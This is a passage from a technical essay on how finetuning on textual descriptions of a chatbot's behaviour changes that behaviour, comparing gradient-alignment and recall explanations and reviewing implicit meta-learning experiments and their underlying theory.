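s(θ₁) − s(θ₀) = ∫₀¹ ⟨∇s(θ₀ + tΔθ), Δθ⟩ dt

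where t runs from 0 at the old weights to 1 at the new ones. This equation is exact. If the behaviour has become more likely, the inner product must be positive somewhere along the line between the two sets of weights, whatever the network does internally. For a small step, the integral reduces to the first-order formula.

The recall account can be put into the same terms. Let r(θ) be how strongly the model retrieves "German" when it reads "Pangolin", and suppose that the behaviour depends on the weights only through r, so that s = g(r). By the chain rule,

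∇s = g′(r) ∇r, and so Δs ≈ g′(r) ⟨∇r, Δθ⟩

If a training step raises r by 0.1, and each unit of r adds 0.3 nats to the log-odds of a German reply, the step adds 0.03 nats. The two-weight example of the direct-update account gave the same figure, so a researcher who saw only the gradients could not tell which of the two models retrieves anything.

In fact, Feng and colleagues used this very quantity to find where the model stores a fact. In its linear form, their score for an informative component C is

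I_C = (∂R/∂W_C)(W′_C − W_C)

where R is the log-probability of the correct answer to the implication, W_C is the component's weights before finetuning and W′_C its weights afterwards. This is the first-order formula for one component. Feng and colleagues read a high score as the location of a fact that other components retrieve, while a defender of the direct-update account could read it as the place where training moved the behaviour.

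Alignment measurements can still count against the direct-update account. If the inner product at the pretrained weights is zero or negative and the behaviour appears anyway, something later in training must have produced it. Suppose the behaviour depends on the product of two weights, a × b, where a links Pangolin to German and b makes the reply follow that link. If both start at zero, the gradient of the product is also zero, so the first small step on the description has no first-order effect on behaviour. A retrieval mechanism that finetuning has to build from nothing would likewise show no alignment at first, while one that pretraining has already built would show it from the start.

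To tell the accounts apart, researchers therefore have to intervene, or at least measure recall and behaviour separately. Five tests could help. No one appears to have run any of them in full on descriptions of a system's behaviour, though several studies of factual knowledge come close.

### Removing the part of the update that moves behaviour

The two-weight example suggests the first test. At each training step on the description, the experimenter subtracts the component of the step that lies along ∇s:

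Δθ′ = Δθ − (⟨Δθ, ∇s⟩ / ‖∇s‖²) ∇s

By construction, the step that remains after the subtraction leaves the behaviour unchanged to first order on either account. With Adam, this requires subtracting after the optimiser has rescaled the gradient. The two accounts make different predictions about recall. If the direct-update account is right, the model should still learn the description and answer questions about Pangolin while replying to Pangolin's users in English. If the behaviour depends on retrieving the fact, blocking the behaviour should also block the retrieval, and answers about Pangolin should get worse. The experimenter should compute ∇s on some prompts and measure behaviour on others, because the result is nearly guaranteed for the prompts used in the subtraction.

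An experiment by Feng and colleagues shows how good recall without the behaviour could mislead as evidence for the direct-update account. They kept some layers at their pretrained weights, either by freezing them during finetuning or by resetting them afterwards. Besides the facts about where people live, they used facts such as "The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe", which they tested by asking for the mayor of the city that contains a certain landmark. To answer, the model must first look up which city contains the landmark, then look up the new fact about that city's mayor. The table gives mean ranks, where 0 is best.

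| Layers kept at pretrained weights | Residence: fact | Residence: implication | Mayor: fact | Mayor: implication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24, during finetuning | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Last 8, during finetuning | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 6.60 |
| First 24, reset afterwards | 5.10 | 8.40 | 0.95 | 1.85 |
| Last 8, reset afterwards | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 6.30 |
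| All (no finetuning) | 9.20 | 9.25 | 9.10 | 9.50 |

With the first 24 layers frozen, the model recalled perfectly where people lived but mostly failed on the implications, yet the paper's explanation relies on recall throughout. The model had to store the new fact in the last eight layers, which is too late in the computation for it to also look up the city's language. A better test would also ask questions that need the fact early, such as what the capital is of the country whose language Pangolin speaks. If the model can answer those and still doesn't reply in German, storage in the wrong layers is a less likely explanation.

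*How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (Sun, Aksitov and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing actual removal. The team trained models on 1,320 unusual texts, one at a time. After training on a text that linked joy with the colour vermilion, the model also gave vermilion as the colour of sand, human skin and polluted water. Nothing in the text implies this, so it is hard to explain as sensible use of a recalled statement, although faulty retrieval could produce it. Two remedies, including one that discards the largest entries of each weight update, cut this spillover by 50% to 95% while the models still learned the text. Learning a text is therefore at least partly separable from spreading its content elsewhere. But the team chose which entries to discard by size, without regard to their alignment with a behaviour, and an unwanted colour word is very different from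 a described behaviour.

### Disabling the fact after training

The second test leaves training unchanged and alters the stored fact afterwards. The experimenter finds the weights that matter for answering questions about Pangolin and restores their pretrained values, or edits the model so that it gives a different answer. If the recall account is right, removing the fact should stop the German replies, and changing it from German to French should make the model reply in French. If the direct-update account is right, the model should keep replying in German even when it no longer gives German as Pangolin's language.

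The edit must not consist of further training on "Pangolin answers in French", because that is itself a description, and its gradient would push replies towards French according to the direct-update account. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) reports that changing one fact can turn correct answers into wrong ones for facts up to five links away. An edit might therefore remove the behaviour through general damage to what the model associates with the name "Pangolin", so the experimenter needs to check whether edits of equal size to unrelated facts also remove the behaviour.

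Behaviour that survives apparent forgetting is ambiguous too, because the model may still hold the fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes facts that a model lacks from facts that it holds but cannot recall from a question alone. For example, a model might fail to say where the band Oasis played its first show until it has written something about the band's early days in Manchester. If a prompt addressed to Pangolin is a better cue than the experimenter's question, the behaviour could still depend on recall.

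The experiments in the last rows of the table come closest to this test. Resetting the first 24 layers made the model worse at both the residence facts and their implications, as the recall account predicts, but those layers might also affect the answers directly. Resetting the last eight layers left recall of the mayors almost perfect but ruined performance on the implications. Nief and colleagues disabled retrieval more precisely by grafting weights, but they tested only whether the model could complete facts like those in training. To tell the two accounts apart, someone would have to repeat the grafting with a model finetuned on descriptions and check whether it replies in German.

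### Teaching the skill after the description

Suppose the description says that Pangolin answers in Velk, an invented language the model has never seen a sentence of. After the model learns this, the experimenter teaches it Velk from lessons that never mention Pangolin. The recall account predicts that Pangolin will now answer in Velk, because the model can retrieve the old statement and apply the new skill. The direct-update account predicts little or no Velk, because the model had no weights for writing Velk that could be changed when it learned the description.

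A weight-grafting experiment by Feng and colleagues comes fairly close to a test that would tell the two accounts apart. They invented two relations, "dax" and "wug", and assigned an animal to each city, so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implies "John Doe wug the tiger". One model learned "dax" facts and then the matching "wug" statements. Another learned only "dax" facts, with the names reassigned to different cities. They then added the weight change from the first model's "wug" training to the second model. In the second model, the mean rank of the implications of its own facts improved from 9.13 to 1.13. With a control graft from a model that had learned "wug" statements without any facts, the rank was 8.38.

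This is the best evidence for recall among these studies. The second model had never seen a link between Tokyo and tigers when it learned who "daxes" Tokyo, so no tendency formed at that point could have favoured "tiger". The result is muddied because the graft also carried over some of the first model's own answers, and did so more strongly in Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2. The answers were also single words, whereas a chatbot's behaviour has to last for a whole reply.

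The model could also succeed with Velk if the description linked the name Pangolin to whatever representation the model had for the word "Velk", and later lessons attached the language to that same representation. It would then answer in Velk without retrieving a sentence about Pangolin, and the two accounts would be nearly the same. An incidental detail in the description would also help test for this, since a link to the concept alone would not let the model recall that detail.

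A failure would be harder to interpret. The Velk lessons might have damaged the model's memory of the description, so the experimenter has to test recall again at the end. Or the lessons might have taught Velk in too narrow a format. *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) proves, for a very small kind of network, that later finetuning can make stored facts usable without revisiting them, but only if it covers enough of the ways earlier texts expressed such facts. Otherwise the facts stay in the weights, but the model can't use them to answer the new prompts.

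Order also mattered when Feng and colleagues taught a model all the "wug" statements before the corresponding "dax" facts. The model learned both but was much worse at inferring "wug" statements from new facts. Their explanation is that a model learns to look facts up when it is trained on their consequences after learning the facts themselves. The model still generalised a little even with the "wug" statements first, which they attribute to an additional, unknown mechanism. That mechanism could be a direct effect of the updates on the answers, but nothing in the paper favours this explanation over others.

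### Which comes first, recall or behaviour?

An experimenter could also save the model at many points during training and test both recall and behaviour each time. If behaviour depends on recall, behaviour should not change before recall does. On the direct-update account, the log-odds of a German reply could start rising in the first few steps, while the model still can't answer a question about Pangolin.

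Recall and behaviour both have to be measured in nats, because if we counted correct answers, the harder test would seem to improve later. Even in nats, a simultaneous rise would do little to distinguish the two accounts, since a half-learned fact could produce a half-formed behaviour. It would be more informative if behaviour rose before recall, but the question used to test recall might be a poor cue for a fact the model has already stored.

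It may be more informative to plot behaviour against recall for several training runs with different learning rates or wordings. If behaviour depended on recall alone, all the runs should follow one curve. Feng and colleagues' results suggest that they don't for facts and their implications. In OLMo-7b, the facts reached about the same rank at learning rates of 0.000003 and 0.00001, but the model did significantly worse on the implications at the higher rate. This may be because large steps take the model outside the range where the first-order formula holds, or because they store the fact in layers where later processing can't use it.

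### Predicting the effect of each description

The fifth test requires no direct edits to the model's weights or activations. For each of many descriptions, the experimenter uses the pretrained weights to compute the expected first-order effect of finetuning on the matching behaviour. The experimenter then finetunes a fresh copy of the model on that description and compares the measured change with the prediction. If the direct-update account is right, the predictions should be accurate.

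Gradients might also predict behaviour well on the recall account, if the model's retrieval mechanism already exists before finetuning. It is therefore more useful to compare descriptions that the finetuned models recall equally well. If behaviour depends only on recall, these descriptions should have similar effects, once the experimenter adjusts for how well the model performs each behaviour when simply asked to. If gradients still predict which descriptions have larger effects, the case for a direct effect is stronger.

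In *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found a correlation of this kind for edited facts. They studied when a change to one fact carries over to related ones. If an edit makes Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, for instance, the model should also say that he speaks Arabic. For each pair of facts, they computed the cosine similarity between the gradients of the original answers' probabilities. This similarity correlated with how well the edit carried over, at up to 0.85, in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B. The data points fell into two clusters, roughly successful and unsuccessful edits, so one coefficient may not describe either cluster well. They say they haven't shown causation. Their editing methods also changed selected weights directly, without ordinary finetuning on text, so the weight change was not a plain gradient step.

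Two of their failure cases are relevant to descriptions. In the first, the edited models also answered "Syria" when asked which country DiCaprio was not a citizen of, and the gradients for the plain and negated statements were very similar. (The paper's abstract associates its failures with very low similarity, which does not fit this case.) An update that has much the same effect with or without "not" would not explain Meinke and Evans's results well, since many of their descriptions were denials. In the second, edits made in English or Chinese carried over poorly to the other language, and the gradient similarities were close to zero. If that also holds for behaviour, an English sentence about Pangolin should have only a weak direct effect on German replies.

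Gradients also have rivals as predictors. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) predicts which facts an edit will disturb from a single activation vector per fact, with no gradients at all. This is less of a contrast than it seems. For one weight matrix and one token, the gradient is δhᵀ, where h is the activation that enters the matrix and δ is the error signal that comes back from the loss. The inner product of two such gradients is

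⟨δ₁h₁ᵀ, δ₂h₂ᵀ⟩ = (δ₁ · δ₂)(h₁ · h₂)

so similar activations are half of what makes gradients similar. Sun and colleagues found an even simpler predictor. A text caused noticeable spillover only if the model had given its keyword a probability below about 0.001 beforehand. A gradient account can partly explain this, because a rarer word needs a larger total change before the model has learned it.

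The most recent evidence is from Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*. They took relations that models already knew, such as which continent a place is in, and gave each answer an arbitrary animal name. They then tested whether a model finetuned on statements linking Paris with a crab would also link Munich with a crab. Across 70 relations, the best predictor of this generalization was how accurately a simple linear classifier could read the original answer from the model's activations before finetuning. Within each of 11 models, the correlation was between 0.87 and 0.92, and it stayed between 0.70 and 0.82 after they controlled for recall of the original relation and three other factors. Models could recall some facts but did not build on them in the new task, and Mehri and Schütze call these facts inert. The direct-update account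 offers a natural explanation for these results, since places with similar activations will tend to have similar gradients, so an update for Paris spreads to Munich. But the finetuning data were examples of the new relation, which are much closer to demonstrations than to descriptions.

Chen and colleagues also used the gradient of a description to change behaviour. They computed it on their trained reader and used it to choose 0.5% of weight rows to remove from the original model. The original model refused 57.9% of harmful requests. This rose to 64.1% with a description of a safer model and fell to 55.4% with a description of a more permissive one. So the gradient of a description can point towards the behaviour it describes, at least in a model trained to associate weight changes with descriptions. Ordinary finetuning on descriptions does not include that training.

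### If the results are mixed

Both mechanisms may operate in the same model. Suppose a description raises the log-odds of a behaviour by 0.6 nats, and disabling the stored fact reduces this increase to 0.2. Recall may still account for more than two thirds of the effect, because the remaining 0.2 nats might come from a second route to the fact that the experimenter missed. Nief and colleagues found two routes to the same finetuned fact, and in some cases either was sufficient. The effects of recall and direct change may also not be additive. A direct change could make German replies just likely enough that a weakly recalled fact leads the model to reply in German, and then removing either one would remove most of the behaviour.

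The mix could also vary from one description to another. Quokka's description contains its whole reply, which the model could retrieve, while "answers in German" has to affect every word the model writes. Averaging across descriptions would hide any such difference, so results should be reported separately for each one.

A stored conclusion would produce a mixed pattern of results even if only one mechanism were at work. Once the model had drawn the conclusion, its behaviour could survive the loss of the original statement, as the direct-update account predicts, but the model would still be retrieving something when prompted. If drawing the conclusion required a skill the model lacked at the time, teaching that skill later would not supply the missing conclusion. To distinguish a stored conclusion from a changed tendency, the experimenter would have to guess what the model had concluded and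 then erase that as well as the original statement.

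## Implicit meta-learning: learning more from sources that proved reliable

In the example of a model with two weights, the loss on a description could fall with or without a change in behaviour. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Meta- (Out-of-Context) Learning in Neural Networks*, found a comparable result in real language models. They finetuned a model on short statements from two sources, one always right and the other always wrong, and then on new statements from both. The model learned to predict the new statements from both sources equally well, but when it answered questions, it relied more on the statements from the source that had been right.

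The 2024 version of the paper calls this implicit meta-learning. Meta-learning is learning how to learn, and researchers usually produce it with special algorithms. *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (2025), for instance, draws on the literature about such algorithms to examine whether training on a text can have the same effect as using it as a prompt. Krasheninnikov and colleagues claim that ordinary finetuning can also change how strongly a model learns from new text of a given kind.

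### Two tags and two stages

The team chose 2,000 men and 2,000 women from a database of notable people and replaced each name with an alias, a random string of five characters. Six questions about each person covered gender, birth, death, region, occupation and nationality. If xyz stood for Cleopatra, one question was when xyz was born, and the answer was "1st century B.C.". The team gave most dates only to the century or decade, because an exact birthday would identify a famous person almost as well as a name.

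Other training texts, called definitions, stated who an alias stood for. Each consisted of a tag, an alias and a name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The tags were random strings too, so that the model could not rely on what it already knew about words like "define". In the first stage of finetuning, one tag was reliable, meaning it always came with the right person, and the other was unreliable, meaning it always came with the wrong one. For example, a definition with the unreliable tag might give abc as Socrates when, according to the questions, abc lived in the UK. Definitions and questions were separate texts, so the model never saw an alias's definition while answering a question about it.

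The second stage consisted of definitions for new aliases, with no questions. This time the definitions gave the right person under both tags. In the 2023 version of the experiment, the team divided the people as follows:

| Stage | Definition in the training data | Questions in the training data | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Reliable tag, right person | Yes | 25% |
| First | Unreliable tag, wrong person | Yes | 25% |
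| First | None | Yes | 10% |
| First | None (real name instead of an alias) | Yes | 10% |
| Second | Reliable tag, right person | No | 10% |
| Second | Unreliable tag, right person | No | 10% |
| Neither | None | No | 10% |

The main model, Pythia-2.8B, was trained for 20 epochs on the first-stage data and 10 on the second. The team repeated the experiment 20 times with new aliases, new tags and a new random division of the people, so a consistent difference between the tags could not come from the particular strings chosen or from one group of celebrities being easier.

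### Equal loss, unequal answers

In the first stage, the model did better on held-out questions about an alias if it had also trained on a correct definition. Wrong definitions made it do slightly worse than no definition, so it had absorbed some of their content, even though this could only hurt its predictions on the training questions about the same aliases. Something besides usefulness for predicting other texts must therefore affect whether a model internalises a statement, meaning that it treats the statement as true when answering related questions.

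After the second stage, the model answered questions about the new aliases more accurately if their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The training loss did not reward this difference, because the second stage contained no questions and the loss on the definitions was essentially the same for both tags. The gap was much larger for questions that asked for the name of the person behind an alias, a type of question that never appeared in training.

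The effect grew with the tag's reliability. When each tag was right for half of its aliases, the model treated the two tags alike. When one tag was right for 95% of its aliases and the other for 5%, the tag mattered more than whether a given definition was true. When asked who an alias was, the model was more likely to repeat a false definition with the mostly reliable tag than a true one with the mostly unreliable tag, even though it had trained on several questions about each of these aliases. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that models might also treat claims as reliable when many documents repeat them consistently, as with a popular conspiracy theory.

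On one test, definitions with a tag the model had never seen before the second stage did better than definitions with the reliable tag. If the first stage had taught the model to give special credit to the reliable tag, the new tag should have come between the reliable and unreliable ones. Perhaps the model mostly learned to discount the unreliable tag, or the unfamiliar string may have caused larger weight updates. In either case, the paper's 2024 title, which describes models as trusting reliable sources more, may cover only part of what happens.

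The effect was clear only when the person's name came last in the definition, which fits the "reversal curse", the finding that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". The effect also appeared when the model trained on both stages' data together, when the questions were about books and films, and in Llama-2 7B and the larger GPT-Neo models. The paper presents T5-3B, which has a different architecture, as a further replication, but the evidence is mixed. In two-stage training, the effect seems to be present for questions about people but absent for those about creative works. In single-stage training, accuracy fell over time, so that result is hard to interpret.

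### Measuring the gradients before the second stage

The questions contain no tag, so any difference in the answers must come from what the second stage left in the weights. The gradient alignment hypothesis traces this difference to the first stage, which moved the model to weights where the gradient of a reliable-tag definition aligns more closely with the gradients of questions about its alias than the gradient of an unreliable-tag definition does.

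Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this by computing, separately for each tag,

mean alignment = (1/n) Σᵢ (1/k) Σⱼ ρ(∇Defᵢ, ∇QAᵢⱼ)

Here n is the number of definitions, k is the number of questions about each alias, Defᵢ is the i-th definition, and QAᵢⱼ is the j-th question about the same alias, with its answer. Each gradient is an average over all the tokens in the text. The function ρ measures how similar two gradients are, and the main analysis uses cosine similarity.

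They computed these gradients for the second-stage aliases in a model that had trained only on the first stage. The model had therefore never seen the aliases, either in definitions or in questions. All the definitions named the right person, and chance had decided which people went with which tag, so the two groups differed systematically only in the tag. Over ten runs, the average cosine was higher for the reliable tag. (The paper shows the values in plots and describes only their direction in the text.)

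The inner product gave the same ranking as the cosine. A third measure, the squared distance between the two gradients, did not. It showed either no difference or a slight difference the other way. The team's explanation is that the gradients were longer in the reliable group. For two gradients a and b,

‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2⟨a, b⟩

If both gradients have length 1 and the cosine between them is 0.2, the squared distance between them is 1 + 1 − 0.4 = 1.6. If both lengths are 1.2 and the cosine is 0.3, the squared distance is 1.44 + 1.44 − 0.864, or about 2.0, so the second pair is further apart even though it is better aligned.

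The arithmetic in this explanation is sound, but the exception weakens the case for the hypothesis. The underlying theory concerns the variance of gradients, which is an average of squared distances, so the measure that failed to show the expected difference is the one closest to the theory. Over five runs, all three measures favoured the reliable tag on the first-stage data. That result is less informative, because the unreliable definitions in the first stage contradicted the answers, and we would expect their gradients to align poorly with those of the questions anyway.

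The gradients of the questions, like those of the definitions, appeared longer in the reliable group. But the questions contain no tag and the model had not trained on either group, so the question gradients should have had similar lengths in both. Chance differences between the samples could explain the discrepancy, but differences that large could also have contributed to the difference in the cosines.

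The team wanted to compare every definition with every question, but they could keep only a few gradients in memory at a time because each has billions of entries. They therefore compared each definition only with questions about its own alias. This leaves out a useful control. If a definition of xyz were equally well aligned with questions about other aliases, the reliable tag would only make definitions resemble questions in general, and a gradient step on the definition would not teach the model anything about xyz in particular. Noise in the individual gradients also lowers their average cosine, so the raw cosines of two groups with unequal noise are not directly comparable. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) corrects for this in its own measurements.

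Still, the experiment measured alignment before any training on the texts in question, and the alignment differed in the direction that would explain the later answers, so the result is more than an after-the-fact description of the outcome. But measuring alignment cannot distinguish direct updating from recall.

### The batch-size experiment

The hypothesis also suggests why finetuning would align the gradients. Each training step usually uses a small random batch of texts, and earlier theoretical work found that this favours weights at which gradients differ little between batches. The strength of this tendency is inversely proportional to the batch size, so implicit meta-learning should be weaker with larger batches if this tendency causes it.

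The team finetuned Pythia-2.8B to convergence on the data from both stages together, using different batch sizes. The effect weakened as the batches grew, and it almost disappeared with batches of about 16,000 texts, which is nearly the whole training set.

But the model's accuracy also fell on every group of aliases. A model that has learned less from both kinds of definition can show less of a difference between them, so we might see the same decline even if batch size had no influence on alignment. Krasheninnikov and colleagues accept that this makes it hard to attribute the result to the theory. One could separate the two explanations by comparing a large-batch run with an earlier point in a small-batch run, at which both have the same accuracy on the first-stage questions. If the small-batch run already showed a clear difference between the tags, lower overall accuracy would not explain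 the decline.

Pythia-1B showed broadly the same trend over five runs, but there were signs that the trend might reverse at a batch size of 32, where the theory predicts an especially strong effect. The team concluded that gradient alignment is probably part of the mechanism, but that it is unclear what causes the alignment.

### Does the model check the tag when it answers?

The recall account suggests a different explanation, which the paper calls selective retrieval. During the first stage, the model stores definitions in its weights and learns to retrieve them when it answers questions. Because retrieving reliable-tag definitions improves its answers and retrieving unreliable-tag ones makes them worse, the model learns to use the reliable-tag definitions more. In the second stage, it stores new definitions near older ones with the same tag, so it continues to use those with the reliable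 tag more.

If the model uses the tag at the time of the question to determine whether to rely on what it has stored, its activations should contain some trace of the tag. The team gave the model questions about first-stage aliases and trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from its activations whether the alias had a definition in the training data and, if so, which tag the definition carried. They tested the probes on aliases not used to train them. Guessing would be right half the time on either task.

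The probes failed at both tasks when definitions were in the usual order (tag, alias, person), but succeeded when the team changed the order to alias, tag, person. Implicit meta-learning occurs with both orders, so it does not seem to require a readable record of the tag at the time of the question. In a 2024 summary, the team describes selective retrieval as "wrong / incomplete as stated".

The probe's success with the second order is weak evidence about what the model uses. When the alias comes before the tag, next-token training rewards the model for predicting the tag from the alias, which it never has to do when the tag comes first. A probe can therefore find information that the model learned for this prediction but doesn't use in its answers. A failed probe is somewhat better evidence, but a linear classifier may miss information that the model encodes nonlinearly.

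The probe results are evidence against one version of recall, in which the model retrieves a definition along with its tag and then accepts or rejects it. They don't rule out a version in which the tag affects how the model stores the definition, and the team considers something like this plausible. In their refined version, the model retrieves only from where it stores reliable-tag definitions, and it retrieves noise if an alias has no definition there. It is then unclear why the probes could not distinguish noise from a real definition.

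A variant without separate storage places would also fit the results. When the model predicts the person's name in a definition, the tag is in its context and can affect its activations. In the first stage, any link from alias to person that also worked without the unreliable tag would have made the answers worse. The model may therefore have come to process text after the unreliable tag very differently from questions. Similar activations are one of the two factors that make gradients similar, so new definitions with that tag would then mostly change weights that matter only when the tag is present. The loss on these definitions would fall as usual, but the answers would change little, and this would not require any judgement about reliability at question time. A simple check would be to put the unreliable tag in front of the question and see whether the answers improve.

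This variant is hard to assign to either account because both could explain it. Under the direct-update account, the two tags could lead to updates in different weights, with different effects on the answers. Under the recall account, the model could have stored every definition but need the right cue to retrieve some of them.

### Tags that come to mean "true" and "false"

A more intuitive explanation is that the model learns in the first stage that one tag means "is" and the other means "is not". The second stage then effectively trains it on "bgn is Darwin" and "qwe is not Curie", so we would not expect it to treat qwe as Curie afterwards.

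Krasheninnikov and colleagues find this view of the result helpful but not a sufficient explanation. A model that knows what the tags mean can use that knowledge to interpret a definition in its prompt. When the team placed each definition directly before the question, the model relied on definitions with the reliable tag and ignored the others, including for aliases that were new to it. But in the two-stage experiment the tag is absent from the prompt. The model's knowledge that a tag means "is not" doesn't by itself explain why a gradient step on a sentence with that tag should change the weights differently, when the loss rewards only the correct prediction of the name.

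The team also skipped the first stage and finetuned the model directly on definitions that used "is" or "is not" in place of the random tags. The model learned the "is" statements better when the test asked for the person's name, but not when it asked about attributes such as the country where the person lived. With random tags and the first stage, the difference had appeared on both kinds of question. So knowing the meaning of a negation from pretraining had a narrower effect than finetuning on questions that showed which statements to rely on. This supports the team's view that the first stage does more than attach familiar meanings to the two tags.

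The explanation based on the tag's meaning and the one based on gradient alignment could both be correct. If the tag's meaning shapes the activations from which the model predicts the name, it will also shape the gradient and therefore the update. But the paper gives no evidence that the meaning takes effect this way.

### Training from scratch, and on images

All these explanations allow pretraining to play some part, since the model has to know that Cleopatra was a queen before defining xyz as Cleopatra can help it answer a question about xyz's occupation. To test whether the effect needs such knowledge, the team designed a task in which each alias stood for an integer from 0 to 99 and each question was whether that integer was in a list of eight. They trained a small network with the architecture of Pythia-70M from scratch on 8,000 aliases, in the same two stages. Over 50 runs, the network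 again learned more from new definitions with the reliable tag, an effect that was weak but highly statistically significant.

The effect also depended on the number of training questions per alias, which was 12 in the standard version. With more questions, accuracy on held-out questions could easily reach 99%, but correct definitions then made no difference in either stage. Plausibly, the network could work out each number from the questions alone, so it no longer gained anything by learning to use definitions.

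The second variation used images. Each alias was a three-by-three grid of handwritten digits that stood for a grid of labels. A definition image showed the digits below a pattern of black and white squares, which served as the tag, and the network had to give all nine labels. A question image highlighted one digit, and the network had to give only the label for that position. The network was convolutional, a type common in image recognition, with 28.6 million weights, and it trained on both stages' data together. With at least 50 pairs of aliases and label grids, it did much better on questions about aliases defined with the reliable pattern, and the advantage grew with the number of pairs.

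Neither network had learned a language, so the effect does not require a prior concept of a trustworthy source. It is enough that some pattern has predicted which examples help with other examples. The team has asked whether random forests, which combine many decision trees and do not train by gradient descent, would show the same effect. If they did, gradient alignment could not be the general explanation.

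There is less independent evidence. Krasheninnikov and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li, who put a fixed string in front of useful training documents and found that their model answered questions about those documents better. In that experiment, usefulness depended on how often documents about a subject appeared, not on whether they agreed with other texts. No other group appears to have published a replication of the two-stage experiment. The original data were artificial, and the largest model that Krasheninnikov and colleagues used had seven billion weights. The claim that a large model learns more from an encyclopedia than from a forum in this way during pretraining is therefore an extrapolation.

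### Two news sources that disagree

Berglund and colleagues ran a related experiment on descriptions of chatbots. They attributed each description to one of two invented news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, which gave different descriptions of every chatbot. For 40 of the 60 chatbots, the finetuning data also contained descriptions without a source. The paper calls these demonstrations, although they state the task rather than show it being performed. They agreed with TechNews for 100%, 90%, 75% or 50% of the 40 chatbots, and with BusinessNews for the rest. The team then asked GPT-3-175B to state the tasks of the remaining 20 chatbots.

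| How often TechNews was right | How often the model gave TechNews's version |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

The figures are averages over five runs. In the last row, the two sources were equally reliable, so the 60% indicates how far the result can stray from an even split when there is no reason to prefer TechNews. In the middle rows, the model chose TechNews's version more often than TechNews had been right. For example, it did so in 92% of cases when TechNews had been right in 75%. The model need not be very confident to do this, since if it always gives its most likely answer, even a slight preference will lead it to choose the same source nearly every time.

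The experiment cannot show whether the reliable source led to stronger updates. The model trained on both versions of each chatbot's task, so it may have stored both and preferred one when asked. The experiment also had no separate second stage, so the model learned which source to rely on while learning about the test chatbots.

More importantly, the model only had to state what a chatbot does. Berglund and colleagues also tried a version in which it had to behave the way the more reliable source described, but their early results were inconclusive. A more sensitive test would measure the log-odds of a German reply after a second stage of finetuning on new descriptions from each source.

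## Why ordinary training might align gradients

In the two-tag experiment, reliable-tag definitions had gradients closer to those of the related questions before the model had trained on either, though no one had trained the model to have this property. To explain how ordinary finetuning could produce it, Krasheninnikov and colleagues drew on two earlier theoretical results, one about algorithms for learning to learn and one about training in small batches. Both derivations are short, but applying them to the experiment is harder.

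### Two training steps in a row

Let L₁ and L₂ be the losses on two batches of text. Let g₁ and g₂ be their gradients at the starting weights θ, and H₁ and H₂ their Hessians there. A step on the first batch moves the weights by −ηg₁. The training program then computes the gradient of L₂ at the new weights, where by Taylor's theorem it is roughly g₂ − ηH₂g₁. To second order, the two steps together move the weights by

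−η(g₁ + g₂) + η²H₂g₁

If the batches come in the opposite order, the last term is η²H₁g₂ instead. The average over both orders is

−η(g₁ + g₂) + ½η²(H₂g₁ + H₁g₂) = −η(g₁ + g₂) + ½η²∇⟨g₁, g₂⟩

where the equality is the product rule for derivatives. The first term lowers both losses. The second moves the weights in the direction that most increases the inner product of the two gradients, so that a step on either batch helps more with the other.

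This result comes from Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*. (One sentence in the paper gives the direction the wrong sign, but the formulas are right.) They wanted to know why simple training procedures can do much of the work of MAML, or model-agnostic meta-learning, which Finn and colleagues had introduced in 2017. MAML looks for starting weights from which a model learns new tasks quickly. It takes two batches from the same task and minimises the loss on one of them after a step on the other:

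L₂(θ − ηg₁) = L₂(θ) − η⟨g₁, g₂⟩ + O(η²)

MAML minimises this by lowering the loss and raising the inner product. Relative to the term that lowers the loss, the inner-product term is four times as strong in MAML as in two ordinary steps. In both methods, its relative strength grows with the learning rate and the number of successive steps on a task, as long as the product of those two quantities stays small enough for the approximation to hold.

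Nichol and colleagues illustrate the benefit with sine waves of random height and phase. These waves average to zero everywhere, so ordinary training on a mixture of them can only teach a network to predict zero. Networks trained with MAML also predict roughly zero at first, but after 32 gradient steps on ten points from a new wave, they closely match the whole wave. Two models can therefore make nearly the same predictions and still learn very differently from new examples.

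The same illustration shows a difficulty for the gradient alignment hypothesis. Reptile, Nichol and colleagues' algorithm, takes several ordinary steps on one task before moving to another, so its inner-product term involves batches from the same task. Ordinary finetuning draws each batch at random from all the data. The first stage of the two-tag experiment had about 16,000 texts, including only five related questions for each definition. Nearly all pairs of texts in successive batches were therefore unrelated, and the derivation gives related pairs no special weight.

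### Small batches and disagreement between gradients

A step of gradient descent follows a straight line, whereas infinitely small steps would follow a curve, called gradient flow. Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, looked for a slightly different loss whose gradient flow passes through the points that real training visits. When each step uses the whole dataset, gradient flow on L over a time η moves the weights by −η∇L + ½η²H∇L, where H is now the Hessian of L, but a real step moves them by only the first term. Adding (η/4)‖∇L‖² to the loss cancels the second term, because the gradient of ‖∇L‖² is 2H∇L.

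For a dataset divided into m batches, with L_k as the loss on batch k and L as the average over batches, the modified loss is

L̃ = L + (η/4m) Σₖ ‖∇L_k‖²

This describes the average result of one pass through the data, taken over all possible orders of the batches. The added penalty splits into two parts:

L̃ = L + (η/4)‖∇L‖² + (η/4m) Σₖ ‖∇L_k − ∇L‖²

The mean-gradient penalty, (η/4)‖∇L‖², disfavours weights at which the overall loss is steep. The variance penalty, which is the last term, disfavours weights at which the batches pull in different directions. Only the variance penalty depends on the batch size B. For a dataset of N texts, its expected value is

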